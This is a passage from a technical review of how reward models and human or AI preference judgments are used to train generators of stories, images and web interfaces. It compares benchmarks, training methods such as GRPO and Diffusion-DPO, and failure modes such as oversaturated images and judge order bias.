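*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a seemingly harder task, picking the best of four stories. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and several scalar models did worse than that. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the existing models at 66.3%, and the researchers' own reward model reached 75.0%.

AI supplied a large share of the labels, both in the test and in training. The 1,133 groups of four in the test got their labels in three ways:

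| Groups | How the researchers decided which story was best |
|---|---|
| 509 | They assumed that the one human-written story was best, and annotators confirmed it |
| 394 | Four AI judges mostly agreed, and annotators checked their ranking |
| 230 | The AI judges disagreed, so people ranked the stories |

When annotators checking an AI ranking could not decide, the AI ranking was kept. People who see a proposed ranking are also likely to accept it when they are unsure. The resulting labels seem to partly reflect a taste that AI judges share. An AI scoring method from another benchmark picked the labelled winner in 94% of the groups where language models wrote every story, but in only 54% of the groups with a human-written story.

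The training data contains even less human choice. Of roughly 100,000 pairs, about 6,000 came from readership figures on Douban, a Chinese website. In about 30,000 pairs, the winner was a human-written story and the loser was a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by giving it a worse ending. In another 10,000, the winner came from a model that had seen how the human author continued the story, and the loser came from one that had not. The rest used AI judges, or a rule that larger models write better stories, to pick the winner. The researchers checked their assumptions about the damaged and guided stories on 20 examples of each.

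The pairs with damaged stories were the most useful. When the researchers replaced them with other AI-labelled pairs, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9%, while replacing the readership pairs reduced it only to 73.9%. When they simply labelled human stories as winners and AI stories as losers, accuracy was below 30%, probably because the model learned to recognise superficial signs of AI writing.

The scores from the different tests are not directly comparable:

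| Test | Writers | Who chose | Guessing | Best AI judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit users | Reddit voters | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Language models | Trained annotators | 50% | 69% | 82% |
| StoryAlign's test | Language models, some Reddit users | People and AI judges | 25% | 66% | 75% |

Picking one story out of four is harder than picking one out of two. Under the Plackett-Luce model described earlier, GPT-4o's 66% corresponds to about 86% on pairs if the three losing stories in a group are equally good. That is higher than any result in the other two tests, as one would expect if AI judges had helped to write the answers.

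Accuracy also depends on the kind of story. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, picked the winner in 71% of LitBench's pairs but in only 49% of the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. LitBench's amateur stories vary widely in quality, and many of the differences are easy to see. WritingPreferenceBench uses fluent AI texts that have already passed a check for errors, which are harder to tell apart. A policy in training mostly produces texts of this second kind.

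### Should a reward model explain its choice?

Fein and colleagues trained one version of their generative reward model to write out its reasons before choosing. It was 72% accurate, compared with 78% for the versions that simply chose. Ying and colleagues, however, conclude from their own results that judging creative work may require written reasoning.

The LitBench experiment is the cleaner test because the models learned from the same stories with and without reasons. But the reasons came from GPT-4.1, which on its own had picked the winner only 70% of the time. The reward model may have learned to copy mediocre reasoning, in which case the result is more evidence against using those particular reasons than against reasoning in general.

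The reward models in WritingPreferenceBench differ in their training data as well as in whether they reason. The three reasoning models belong to the RM-R1 family. Two of them have 7 billion weights each, but one scored 82% in English and the other 57%. Both write out their reasons, so something else must explain the gap.

In both studies, reasoning made little difference for AI judges without special training. On LitBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, scored 70%. On WritingPreferenceBench, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy.

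Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, provide better evidence in favour of reasoning. At the Chinese company Alibaba, they asked professional screenwriters to choose between two continuations of a story, and collected over 4,000 such choices. They then trained a generative reward model in two stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reasoned verdict on each pair twice, with the stories in both orders. In about 1,400 pairs, both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, and the reward model learned to imitate the reasoning in those.
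2. The reward model then wrote its own reasons for other pairs and earned +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. These were the remaining human pairs, plus pairs on which several AI judges had agreed unanimously.

On 500 new pairs that screenwriters labelled, the largest model scored 63.1% after the first stage and 68.3% after the second. A scalar model of the same size scored 54.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0%. Some of the lead over the scalar model may come from reading both stories together rather than from the reasoning, although reading them together made no difference in LitBench.

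One possible explanation for all these results is that a scalar model may need tens of thousands of examples of the right kind, which LitBench had and Li and colleagues did not. A reasoning model can make up for a lack of examples with what it has already learned about fiction, particularly if training rewards correct verdicts and not just plausible arguments. Testing this would require one experiment that varies both the number of comparisons and how the model learns to reason. Another option is to have people supply the reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains generative reward models on human critiques and tests them on LitBench, among other sets.

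### Do better reward models lead to better stories?

Accuracy on pairs is useful only if it improves what readers get. The simplest test is best-of-$n$ selection. Xia and colleagues had a language model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises and asked people to rank them. Several reward models then each selected one story per premise. People ranked the selection from the researchers' own model below another model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. So the model is useful for choosing among AI stories, even though much of its training data was labelled by AI.

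Li and colleagues went further and used their reward model for reinforcement learning. Their policy, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, was first trained on a large amount of fiction and then on imitating about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Each prompt contained the characters, the story so far and an outline of what should happen next, and the model wrote the next part. The excerpts were at most 2,000 characters long, so the task was closer to writing a scene than a whole story.

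They trained this policy with GRPO. Because the reward model can only compare two stories at a time, they picked one story from each group at random as a reference, and every other story earned +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it lost. This takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but the rewards are cruder. If the reference happens to be the best story in the group, all the others get −1, so the rewards don't distinguish the better ones from the worse.

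The researchers also gave a result 1.5 times the normal weight if the model had been confident and wrong, or unsure and right, and half the normal weight if it had been confident and right. This keeps training from repeating what the model has already learned.

People then compared the trained model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Preferred the new model | Tie | Preferred the other |
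|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with GRPO and a scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row shows a large gain from reinforcement learning. The second row combines two changes, the better reward model and the adjusted weights. To separate their effects, the researchers also trained a version with the adjusted weights and the scalar reward model. The full method beat that version with a win rate of 62.7%, the study's most direct evidence that a more accurate reward model leads to better stories.

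If we leave out ties and assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first two rows suggest that the policy trained with the scalar reward would beat the untrained one only about 56% of the time. This makes sense, since the scalar reward model was right on only 54% of pairs.

The win over Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence for the method, because Gemini had not trained on this format or on the excerpts, and Google has since replaced it with stronger models. The reward model also learned one group of screenwriters' taste, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect other tastes or cultures.

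### Expert readers and everyone else

The largest disagreement in this field is between kinds of reader. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading US writing programmes to imitate famous authors in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with a college education then compared human and AI texts without knowing which was which. (The writers never judged their own work.)

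When the AI models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts strongly preferred the human texts. In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), experts preferred the human texts in 82.7% of comparisons. General readers favoured the AI texts for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors. This time, experts and general readers both favoured the AI texts for quality, with estimated win rates of 58% and 70% respectively. Much of what the experts had disliked, such as the density of clichés, was gone. The model learned by imitation, without comparisons, so preference feedback is not the only way to improve a model's prose. Imitation may be easier for developers who want a particular style and have enough examples of it.

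The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they liked writing that flowed and was clear and easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. A reward model trained on general readers' choices would therefore have encouraged the style that AI models already had in 2024, while one trained on experts' choices would have discouraged it.

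Experts also agree with each other much more than general readers do. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on the quality of the texts written from instructions, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. At those levels, two experts would choose the same text about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. If every pair of texts divided its readers to the same degree, the split would be about 82 to 18 among experts and 64 to 36 among general readers.

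By the formula from the previous section, distinguishing the typical preference from chance would then take about 9 comparisons with experts and about 48 with general readers. A perfect reward model would match a general reader's choice only 64% of the time. LitBench's 56.4% looks better against that limit, although it used different stories and readers.

Other studies show the same pattern. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reviewed tests with seemingly contradictory results. They found that ordinary readers often preferred AI texts, sometimes even to those of canonical authors, while literary experts preferred professional writers. In the paper's own analysis, one group of readers, mostly without literary training, cared about readability, varied vocabulary and sentence complexity.

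A larger experiment from Villanova University in the United States appeared in August 2026. The researchers gave 1,682 readers three human-written stories and an AI version of each, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports that readers found the AI stories more engaging but valued work more when they believed a person had written it. The experiment had many readers but only three pairs of stories, so the result may depend on which stories the researchers picked.

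Readers' opinions of a text can depend on whether they believe a person wrote it. Preference comparisons usually hide who wrote each text, which is the right way to find out which one people like better. But a novel's readers normally know, or think they know, that a person wrote it, and a reward model trained on blind choices cannot account for how much that matters to them.

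## How has it been applied to images?

People can compare two pictures in seconds, so researchers have collected far more comparisons of images than of stories. One public dataset contains over a million image comparisons. Reward models trained on these comparisons predict people's choices about as well as the best reward models for Reddit stories do. Training an image generator on their scores can also produce visible flaws, such as garish colours. Researchers usually check the results with other automatic scorers instead of asking people.

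### Making a picture out of noise

A diffusion model starts with a grid of random coloured dots. A neural network takes the grid and the user's request and estimates the noise in the grid. The computer removes some of that noise and runs the network again on the result. After a few dozen of these denoising steps, the grid has become a picture. During training, the computer adds a known amount of noise to real captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate what was added.

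Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each output, but nobody can compute this for a finished picture because too many paths lead to it from the noise. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as an action. The policy takes the request and the current noisy picture and produces a slightly cleaner picture. The only reward comes at the last step, when a reward model scores the finished picture.

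The probability of a single step is easy to compute. The network suggests a value for every pixel, and the computer adds a little random noise of a known size, so the result follows a bell curve around the suggestion. Suppose the network suggests a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel of a poster, and the random part makes it 0.53. If the finished poster scores above average, the update moves the network's suggestion for similar noisy pictures towards 0.53. If it scores below average, the update moves the suggestion the other way. This is the policy-gradient update from before, added up over the steps:

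$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c),$$

where $c$ is the request, $x_t$ is the noisy picture with $t$ steps to go and $x_{t-1}$ is the next, cleaner one. Every step gets the same credit, just as every word of a story does.

Black and colleagues named the method DDPO and tried it with several rewards. One was the size of the image file, which a user can't control through the request because captions hardly ever mention it. Another came from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict how beautiful people find a picture. For a third, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) described the finished picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the request. The generators in these experiments are long out of date, but later methods still treat denoising as a series of actions.

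### Flow models and Flow-GRPO

Many newer image generators are flow models, which learn to move in a straight line from noise to picture. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in a training picture and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along the line its brightness is 0.2, and the network learns that it has to rise by 1.2 over the whole line. A step covering a tenth of the line takes it from 0.2 to 0.32. When the model makes a new picture, the network has to estimate this direction without access to the final picture.

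A flow model normally adds no noise while generating a picture, so the same starting noise always leads to the same result. Reinforcement learning needs more variation, because it works by trying different actions and reinforcing the better ones. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the direction of each step to compensate, so that in theory the overall mix of pictures stays the same. The model learned slowly when too little noise was added, and too much made the pictures so bad that they earned no reward.

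With this change, GRPO works as it does for text. The KL penalty is easy to compute because at each step it depends only on the squared distance between the trained model's output and the reference model's. The researchers used 10 denoising steps per picture in training, compared with 40 in normal use. The training pictures were rougher, but training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward.

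Two of the three tests used verifiable rewards. In one, a program detected the objects in a picture and checked whether their number, colour and position matched the request. Training raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of such requests. In the other, the model had to draw a sign with given words on it, and the reward fell with every wrong or missing letter. A sign that says "JAZ" instead of "JAZZ" would earn 0.75. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

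Neither reward measures whether a picture looks good. The model trained to place objects correctly also reached 95% without a KL penalty, but its pictures for other requests got much worse, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the score fell only to 4.01.

### Diffusion-DPO: learning directly from pairs

Developers can also train on pairs of pictures without a reward model. DPO, described earlier, raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, but a diffusion model doesn't provide those probabilities. Diffusion-DPO therefore uses the network's skill at denoising a picture as a stand-in for the picture's probability. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, the method replaces the loss for a whole path from noise to picture with an upper bound that the computer can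 work out one step at a time. Each update has three stages:

1. The computer takes a chosen and a rejected picture for the same request and adds noise to both.
2. The policy and a frozen reference model each estimate the noise in both pictures, and the computer measures their errors.
3. The update rewards the policy for improving on the reference model more for the chosen picture than for the rejected one.

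*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the loss. Writing $e^+$ for the squared error on the chosen picture and $e^-$ for the error on the rejected one, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(-k\,\big[(e^+_\theta - e^+_{\text{ref}}) - (e^-_\theta - e^-_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big),$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the amount of noise. As with ordinary DPO, the loss starts at 0.69. Suppose that after some training the policy's error has fallen by 0.01 on the chosen picture and risen by 0.01 on the rejected one. With $k = 100$, the loss is now 0.13.

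The loss would be the same if the error had risen by 0.01 on the chosen picture and by 0.03 on the rejected one. So, like ordinary DPO, the method can reduce its loss while getting worse at both pictures.

### Who chose the pictures?

The first large datasets of image preferences appeared in 2023. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), people used a free web app to make pictures. A user wrote a request, saw two pictures, and either picked the better one or declared a tie. When the user picked one, the app replaced the other with a new picture. The researchers trained a reward model called PickScore on these choices. A later version of the dataset has over a million examples. *InPO* (2025), which tests a method related to Diffusion-DPO, leaves out about 12% of them because they show no clear preference.

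The people behind Pick-a-Pic judged pictures that they had asked for themselves, so they knew what they wanted. Other projects hired annotators, who could only go by the written request. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, compare the main datasets and test the reward models built on them, including three versions of their own Human Preference Score (HPS):

| Reward model | Who chose | From how many pictures | Choices | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
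|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Annotators | Two | 137,000 | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| HPS (2023) | Users | Four | 25,000 | not given | 63.8% |
| PickScore (2023) | Users | Two | 584,000 | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | Annotators | Two | 798,000 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Annotators and Midjourney users | Two or four | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.9% |

A model's accuracy on its own test set depends as much on the test as on the model. PickScore reached 79.8% on HPSv2's test set, well above its result on its own test set, Pick-a-Pic. One likely reason is that each Pick-a-Pic label is one user's choice, which is harder to predict than a panel's verdict.

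For HPSv3, annotators chose the better of two pictures based on beauty, match with the request and overall coherence. To qualify, they had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, which would happen by guessing about once in 170 attempts. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the researchers trained only on pairs with a clear verdict. This makes the labels reliable but removes the pairs on which tastes differ, so the reward model never learns that some audiences are divided. The Midjourney choices came from users of that image generator, who picked a favourite from four pictures.

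The new training data explains little of HPSv3's improvement over the older reward models, even though those models were trained mostly on pictures from early diffusion models and HPSv3's test set includes newer generators and real photographs. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP, the older type of network behind HPSv2 and PickScore, on the new comparisons, and it reached only 63.5% accuracy. A vision-language model with 7 billion weights reached 76.3% on the same data. HPSv3 also gives each picture a range of scores instead of a single one, which raised accuracy to 76.9%.

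HPSv3 is less accurate on comparisons from other datasets. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that it matched experts' choices 60.2% of the time on the image-generation part of MM-RewardBench2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model without special training for this task, reached 75.1% there and 76.6% on HPSv3's own test set. A general AI judge is therefore probably now the strongest scorer for pictures of all kinds, although HPSv3 is much smaller and cheaper to run.

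All these reward models predict the choices of a crowd. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons.

### Do people like the results?

Ma and colleagues asked people to judge pictures selected with HPSv3. Their procedure is a more elaborate form of best-of-$n$ selection and doesn't train the generators. Four generators each make four pictures for a request, and the generator with the best average score then makes a new batch. The computer picks the highest-scoring picture, adds some noise to it and has the generator denoise it again. After four rounds of this, the user gets the picture with the highest score.

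The researchers ran the same procedure with different reward models and had people compare the final pictures for 100 requests. People preferred HPSv3's selections to ImageReward's 87% of the time, and also preferred them to PickScore's and HPSv2's. The 87% win rate is far too high to be luck, so a more accurate reward model did lead to pictures that people liked better. The comparison doesn't show how much people would prefer the output of a generator trained on HPSv3, because training can move a generator much further than selection can towards pictures that the reward model scores too highly.

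There is less evidence from human judges for training methods. The results for Flow-GRPO and the two newer methods below come from automatic measures. The term "win rate" can also mislead, because most win rates in *InPO*, which also includes a user study, count how often an automatic scorer such as PickScore scores one model's pictures higher. PickScore and the models it scores were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a high win rate may partly reflect quirks they share from that data.

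### Garish colours, one style and forgotten requests

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model from 2024, on scores from HPSv2. The scores kept rising, but after about 160 updates the pictures collapsed into glaring, oversaturated colours. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. Colour problems can appear even without training, since Ma and colleagues saw oversaturated pictures when they used PickScore only for selection.

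Training on a preference reward can also make a generator's images less varied. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on PickScore without a KL penalty, automatic measures of quality stayed high, but all the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this with almost no loss of reward (23.31 instead of 23.41), though training took longer. For a designer who wants eight different ideas for a poster, the loss of variety could matter more than a small gain in quality.

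The third common fault is that trained models follow requests less well. After FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2, its score on UniGenBench, which tests this ability, fell from 61.3 to 58.8, partly because it failed more often to use the requested style. Adding a second reward for matching the text raised the score to 61.8, but some oversaturation remained.

Other reward models did not detect these faults. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, none of which were used in training, all scored the HPSv2-trained model higher than the original. Good results on several automatic scorers are therefore weak evidence that pictures have improved, because the scorers can all miss the same faults.

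### Pref-GRPO: contests instead of scores

Wang and colleagues blame these faults largely on how GRPO handles scores that are close together. Pictures for the same request often get almost the same score, and GRPO magnifies the tiny gaps when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then reinforces whatever earned an extra hundredth of a point, which may only be slightly brighter colours.

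Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. If the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the best of eight posters gets an advantage of +1.53, no matter how much better it is than the others.

This doesn't fully solve the problem Wang and colleagues describe. Comparing eight nearly identical posters still ranks them from best to worst, so the update can still magnify unimportant differences. Their experiment helps show where the improvement came from.

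They trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 requests with groups of eight pictures and tested each version on 600 new requests, with four pictures per request. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each picture against a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object had the right colour. (Its answers matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.)

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
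|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward's scores, turned into contests | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

In the fourth row, the researchers kept UnifiedReward but counted how many rivals each picture outscored. In the examples they show, this greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, so contests seem to make training more stable. But this change accounts for only about an eighth of Pref-GRPO's lead over UnifiedReward on UniGenBench, and about a quarter on GenEval. Most of the lead must come from Pref-GRPO's different judge, which looks at both pictures together.

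The trained model improved most over the original at combining several concepts in one picture, from 47 to 62, and at drawing legible text, from 32 to 47. It still scored well below the best commercial generators of 2025, several of which scored above 85 on the same test.

The contests slowed the reward calculation from 3 seconds per update to 7. The computer judged each pair only once, so any bias towards the picture shown first would have affected the rewards. This may not matter much, because the final score on UniGenBench was still 67.9 when the researchers reversed 10% of the verdicts at random.

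### A designer's version

Contests can also use a fixed set of good examples as opponents. In *Training AI to Paint with Code*, Narreddi (2026) describes how a designer and a friend trained a language model to paint watercolour flowers by writing code. Their first reward combined nine measures, including scores from AI judges for beauty, technique and depth. The reward stopped rising at about 0.65, and every picture was the same flat, clip-art flower with five round petals.

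Five of the nine measures were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.95. Another, code length, made up about a third of the reward but stopped varying early in training, so it no longer helped to tell good pictures from bad ones.

Narreddi then rated 1,664 pictures by hand as "love", "okay" or "nope" and built a pool of 581 reference pictures from them. In the new version, an AI judge compared each new painting with two pictures from the pool, and the share of wins made up 60% of the reward. HPSv3 supplied another 30%. The model reached the old ceiling of 0.65 three times as fast and kept improving, but this comparison means little because the two rewards measure different things. Nobody ran a blind test of the paintings. Still, the project shows how one person's taste can be built into the reward without a large dataset. Narreddi suggested training a small reward model on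 the ratings next.

### Auto-Rubric as Reward

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* has a model work out written criteria from human choices, then uses them to judge new pictures. It needs as few as 100 comparisons:

1. A vision-language model sees two pictures and which one a person chose, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. It does this five times for each pair.
2. In a separate check, the model applies the criteria to the same pair. If they don't lead to the person's choice, it revises them up to five times and then gives up. About 87% pass at the first attempt.
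3. The model merges the surviving criteria into one rubric, which an AI judge uses for every later comparison.

With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.3% on HPSv3's test set and from 75.1% to 78.9% on MM-RewardBench2. Weaker judges usually gained more.

These averages hide a serious bias from picture order. On HPSv3's test set, Gemini without a rubric was right 91.7% of the time with the pictures in their original order, but only 61.5% when the researchers swapped them. So for at least 30% of pairs, its verdict depended on which picture came first. The rubric reduced this 30.2-point gap only to 27.8 points. Adding a few examples of human choices, with reasons, reduced it to 8.9 points and raised average accuracy to 90.8%. With the same kind of examples, GPT-5 reached 88.8% and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85.0%, while no judge without them got above 80% on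 this test set. The researchers report these figures only in their test of order bias, which would be worth repeating on other datasets.

For training, the policy makes two pictures for each request and the judge picks one. The winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −0.1, spread evenly over the denoising steps. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev this way with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, with and without the rubric:

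| | GenEval | DPG-Bench | UniGenBench++ (short requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.66 | 83.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained with the judge alone | 0.77 | 85.0 | 64.8 |
| Trained with the judge and rubric | 0.80 | 85.8 | 65.9 |

All three tests measure how well pictures match detailed requests. Most of the improvement came from training with a good judge, and the rubric added a fifth to two fifths of the total gain. Pref-GRPO improved the same generator more on UniGenBench and less on GenEval. But it had an advantage on UniGenBench because the same procedure produced both its training requests and the test requests.

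The rubric that Gemini wrote for these experiments has ten themes, such as lighting, anatomy, legible text and signs of AI generation. It lists familiar faults to avoid, such as plastic-looking surfaces and neon colours. None of the themes covers whether the picture shows what the user asked for, although the judge also sees the request. Many of the criteria are also written as if a picture should look like a photograph, with realistic shadows and fine surface texture. A jazz poster in three flat colours would score badly on those criteria, even if the village wanted that style.

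## How has it been applied to user interfaces, and what if designers disagree?

A designer can judge a web page almost as quickly as a poster, but the page also has to work, because a language model makes it by writing code. Researchers have trained models on designers' choices between screenshots, on designers' edits, and on the votes of people who tried the finished pages. The results are promising, though most of the experiments are small. People with design training also often disagree about which of two screens is better, a problem that more data won't remove.

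### From a request to a reward

Suppose the village wants a page that sells tickets for its jazz concert. Training a model on designers' choices takes six steps:

1. A language model receives the request and writes the code for several different pages.
2. A browser runs (or renders) each page's code and takes a screenshot.
3. A designer looks at two screenshots and picks the better one.
4. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any screenshot together with its request.
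5. The language model writes thousands of new pages, and the reward model scores their screenshots.
6. Training makes the code behind high-scoring screenshots more probable.

The reward model does not need the code as input, because the training methods described earlier use only its score for each output.

An early system, *UICoder* (Wu, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), used no feedback from designers. It trained a model with 15.5 billion weights to write app screens in SwiftUI, a toolkit for Apple's devices. A compiler rejected code with errors, and CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, scored the screenshots of the rest. The model then trained on its own best outputs. At first, only 0.4% of its programs passed these filters. After four rounds, 79% compiled, up from 3%.

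Six members of the research team made about 3,000 comparisons between the models' screens. The resulting scores imply that people would choose the new model's screens over the original's 87% of the time, and over GPT-4's 37% of the time. Code that didn't compile lost automatically, so the new model's advantage over the original is mostly that its code compiled.

These models are long out of date, but their remaining faults show why designers' judgment is useful. CLIP could detect when a screen had little to do with the request, but it was poor at comparing subtle design choices and sometimes gave a high score to a screen that simply displayed the words of the request. The trained model still produced overflowing text and weak contrast.

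### Four ways to give feedback

Choosing between two pages may not be the best use of a designer's time. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) compared such choices with three alternatives. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, to write 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. They kept the eight pages per description that scored highest on UIClip, a version of CLIP trained on web pages with deliberately added flaws. This removed most of the obvious failures.

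The researchers recruited 21 designers at a large technology company, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of these tasks, in random order:

- ranking, which meant picking the better of two pages
- commenting, which meant writing a list of criticisms of one page
- sketching, which meant marking a spot or drawing a box on the page and attaching a comment to it
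- revising, which meant changing the page directly in design software

This produced 1,460 annotations, each being all the feedback a designer gave on one page or one choice between two pages. Ranking was by far the fastest method, at 4.8 choices a minute, while a revision took 3.45 minutes on average. But ranking is the least like designers' normal work. Designers estimated that they spend 9% of their working time on tasks like ranking, compared with 33% on tasks like revising.

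### How an edit becomes a comparison

When a designer revises a page, the revised page counts as better than the original, so the revision directly gives a comparison. Comments and sketches need another step because the designer only describes what should change. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder rewrite the page's code using the designer's comments, then counted the new version as better than the old one.

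For sketches, a program also found the part of the page that overlapped most with the designer's box and attached that part's code to the comment. If a designer draws a box around the price of a ticket and writes "make this text larger", the model can identify which text to enlarge. A general comment about poor information hierarchy is harder to act on, and the rewritten page still counts as the winner even though it may be no better than the original.

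Six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction, checked the quality of these comparisons. They chose the better page in pairs from all four tasks, without knowing which page was supposed to win.

| Feedback | Comparisons collected | Researchers chose the same winner | Comparisons needed for that agreement to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | No agreement beyond chance |
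| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% | 180 |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% | 52 |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% | 14 |

The last column applies the formula from the section on how many comparisons training takes. The designers spent the same time on each task, so the table roughly shows what each kind of feedback produced in that time. Sketches and revisions supplied three to five times as many comparisons as the formula requires, while comments supplied slightly too few. The percentages are uncertain by about 7 points either way because the researchers made only 695 judgments in total.

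The two groups of experts agreed only 49.2% of the time, which is very low, but the four percentages don't measure quite the same thing. In a ranked pair, the designer chose between two different pages that had both passed the filter, so the pages were often about equally good. In a revised pair, one page is a professional's attempt to fix the other. People can agree that a fix helped and still disagree about which of two finished designs is better. Even with revised pairs, the researchers preferred the original page about a quarter of the time.

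According to Wu and colleagues, one advantage of edits is that they avoid some disagreements between designers. Suppose the total price is hard to find on a ticket page. One designer might highlight it in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. Both versions are better than the original, so their feedback doesn't conflict. If the designers could only rank two pages where the price was hard to find, neither could point out the problem. But the edits don't show which fix is better, and a reward model still has to give each one a score.

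### Training on the designers' feedback

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, starting from UIClip. With so few comparisons, they adjusted only its last layer. They also mixed in pairs that UIClip itself had labelled, so that the reward model would see some of the poor pages that the filter had removed. The loss for each comparison was

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\; s_{\text{rejected}} - s_{\text{chosen}} + m\big),$$

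where $s$ is a page's score and $m$, the margin, was 0.01. If the chosen page leads by 0.004, the loss is 0.006. Once its lead reaches 0.01, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone. This suits edits better than the Bradley-Terry loss, which can push two nearly identical pages far apart if people reliably prefer one of them.

Next, the code model generated about 400,000 pages from 11,600 descriptions, and the reward model scored a screenshot of each page. For each description, the page with the highest score became the chosen output, and another page picked at random became the rejected one. The code model trained on these pairs once, using ORPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

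The study used preference optimisation on a fixed set of scored pages rather than a live reinforcement learning loop, so the code model had fewer chances to find pages that the reward model overrates. The study therefore provides little evidence about how reliable the reward would remain in longer training.

The same six researchers then made 405 blind comparisons of screenshots from six models. They liked the model trained on sketches best, with the one trained on revisions close behind, and both beat the original model. Training on rankings or comments brought no improvement. A version trained with UIClip and no designer feedback also beat the original, partly because it avoided obvious flaws such as overlapping text.

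Rankings may still be useful despite this result. The judges were the same people who had agreed with the designers' rankings only 49.2% of the time, so even a model that had learned the designers' taste perfectly might not have pleased the judges. Using outside designers as judges would have been a fairer test. A thousand rankings is also very few compared with the hundreds of thousands used to train the image reward models described earlier.

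In a second experiment, the researchers used the reward model built from sketches to train two other models, a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer Qwen3-Coder. Both improved, and the judges significantly preferred the trained Qwen3-Coder's pages to those of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model when the study first came out in 2025. This result required only 181 annotations, which took the designers less than four hours in total.

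OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, and the comparison covered a narrow task. The judges saw only a screenshot of each page, the training prompt ruled out JavaScript, and the researchers cut off every model's output at 4,096 tokens. The choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback. Qwen3-Coder without design training did significantly better than the best design-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

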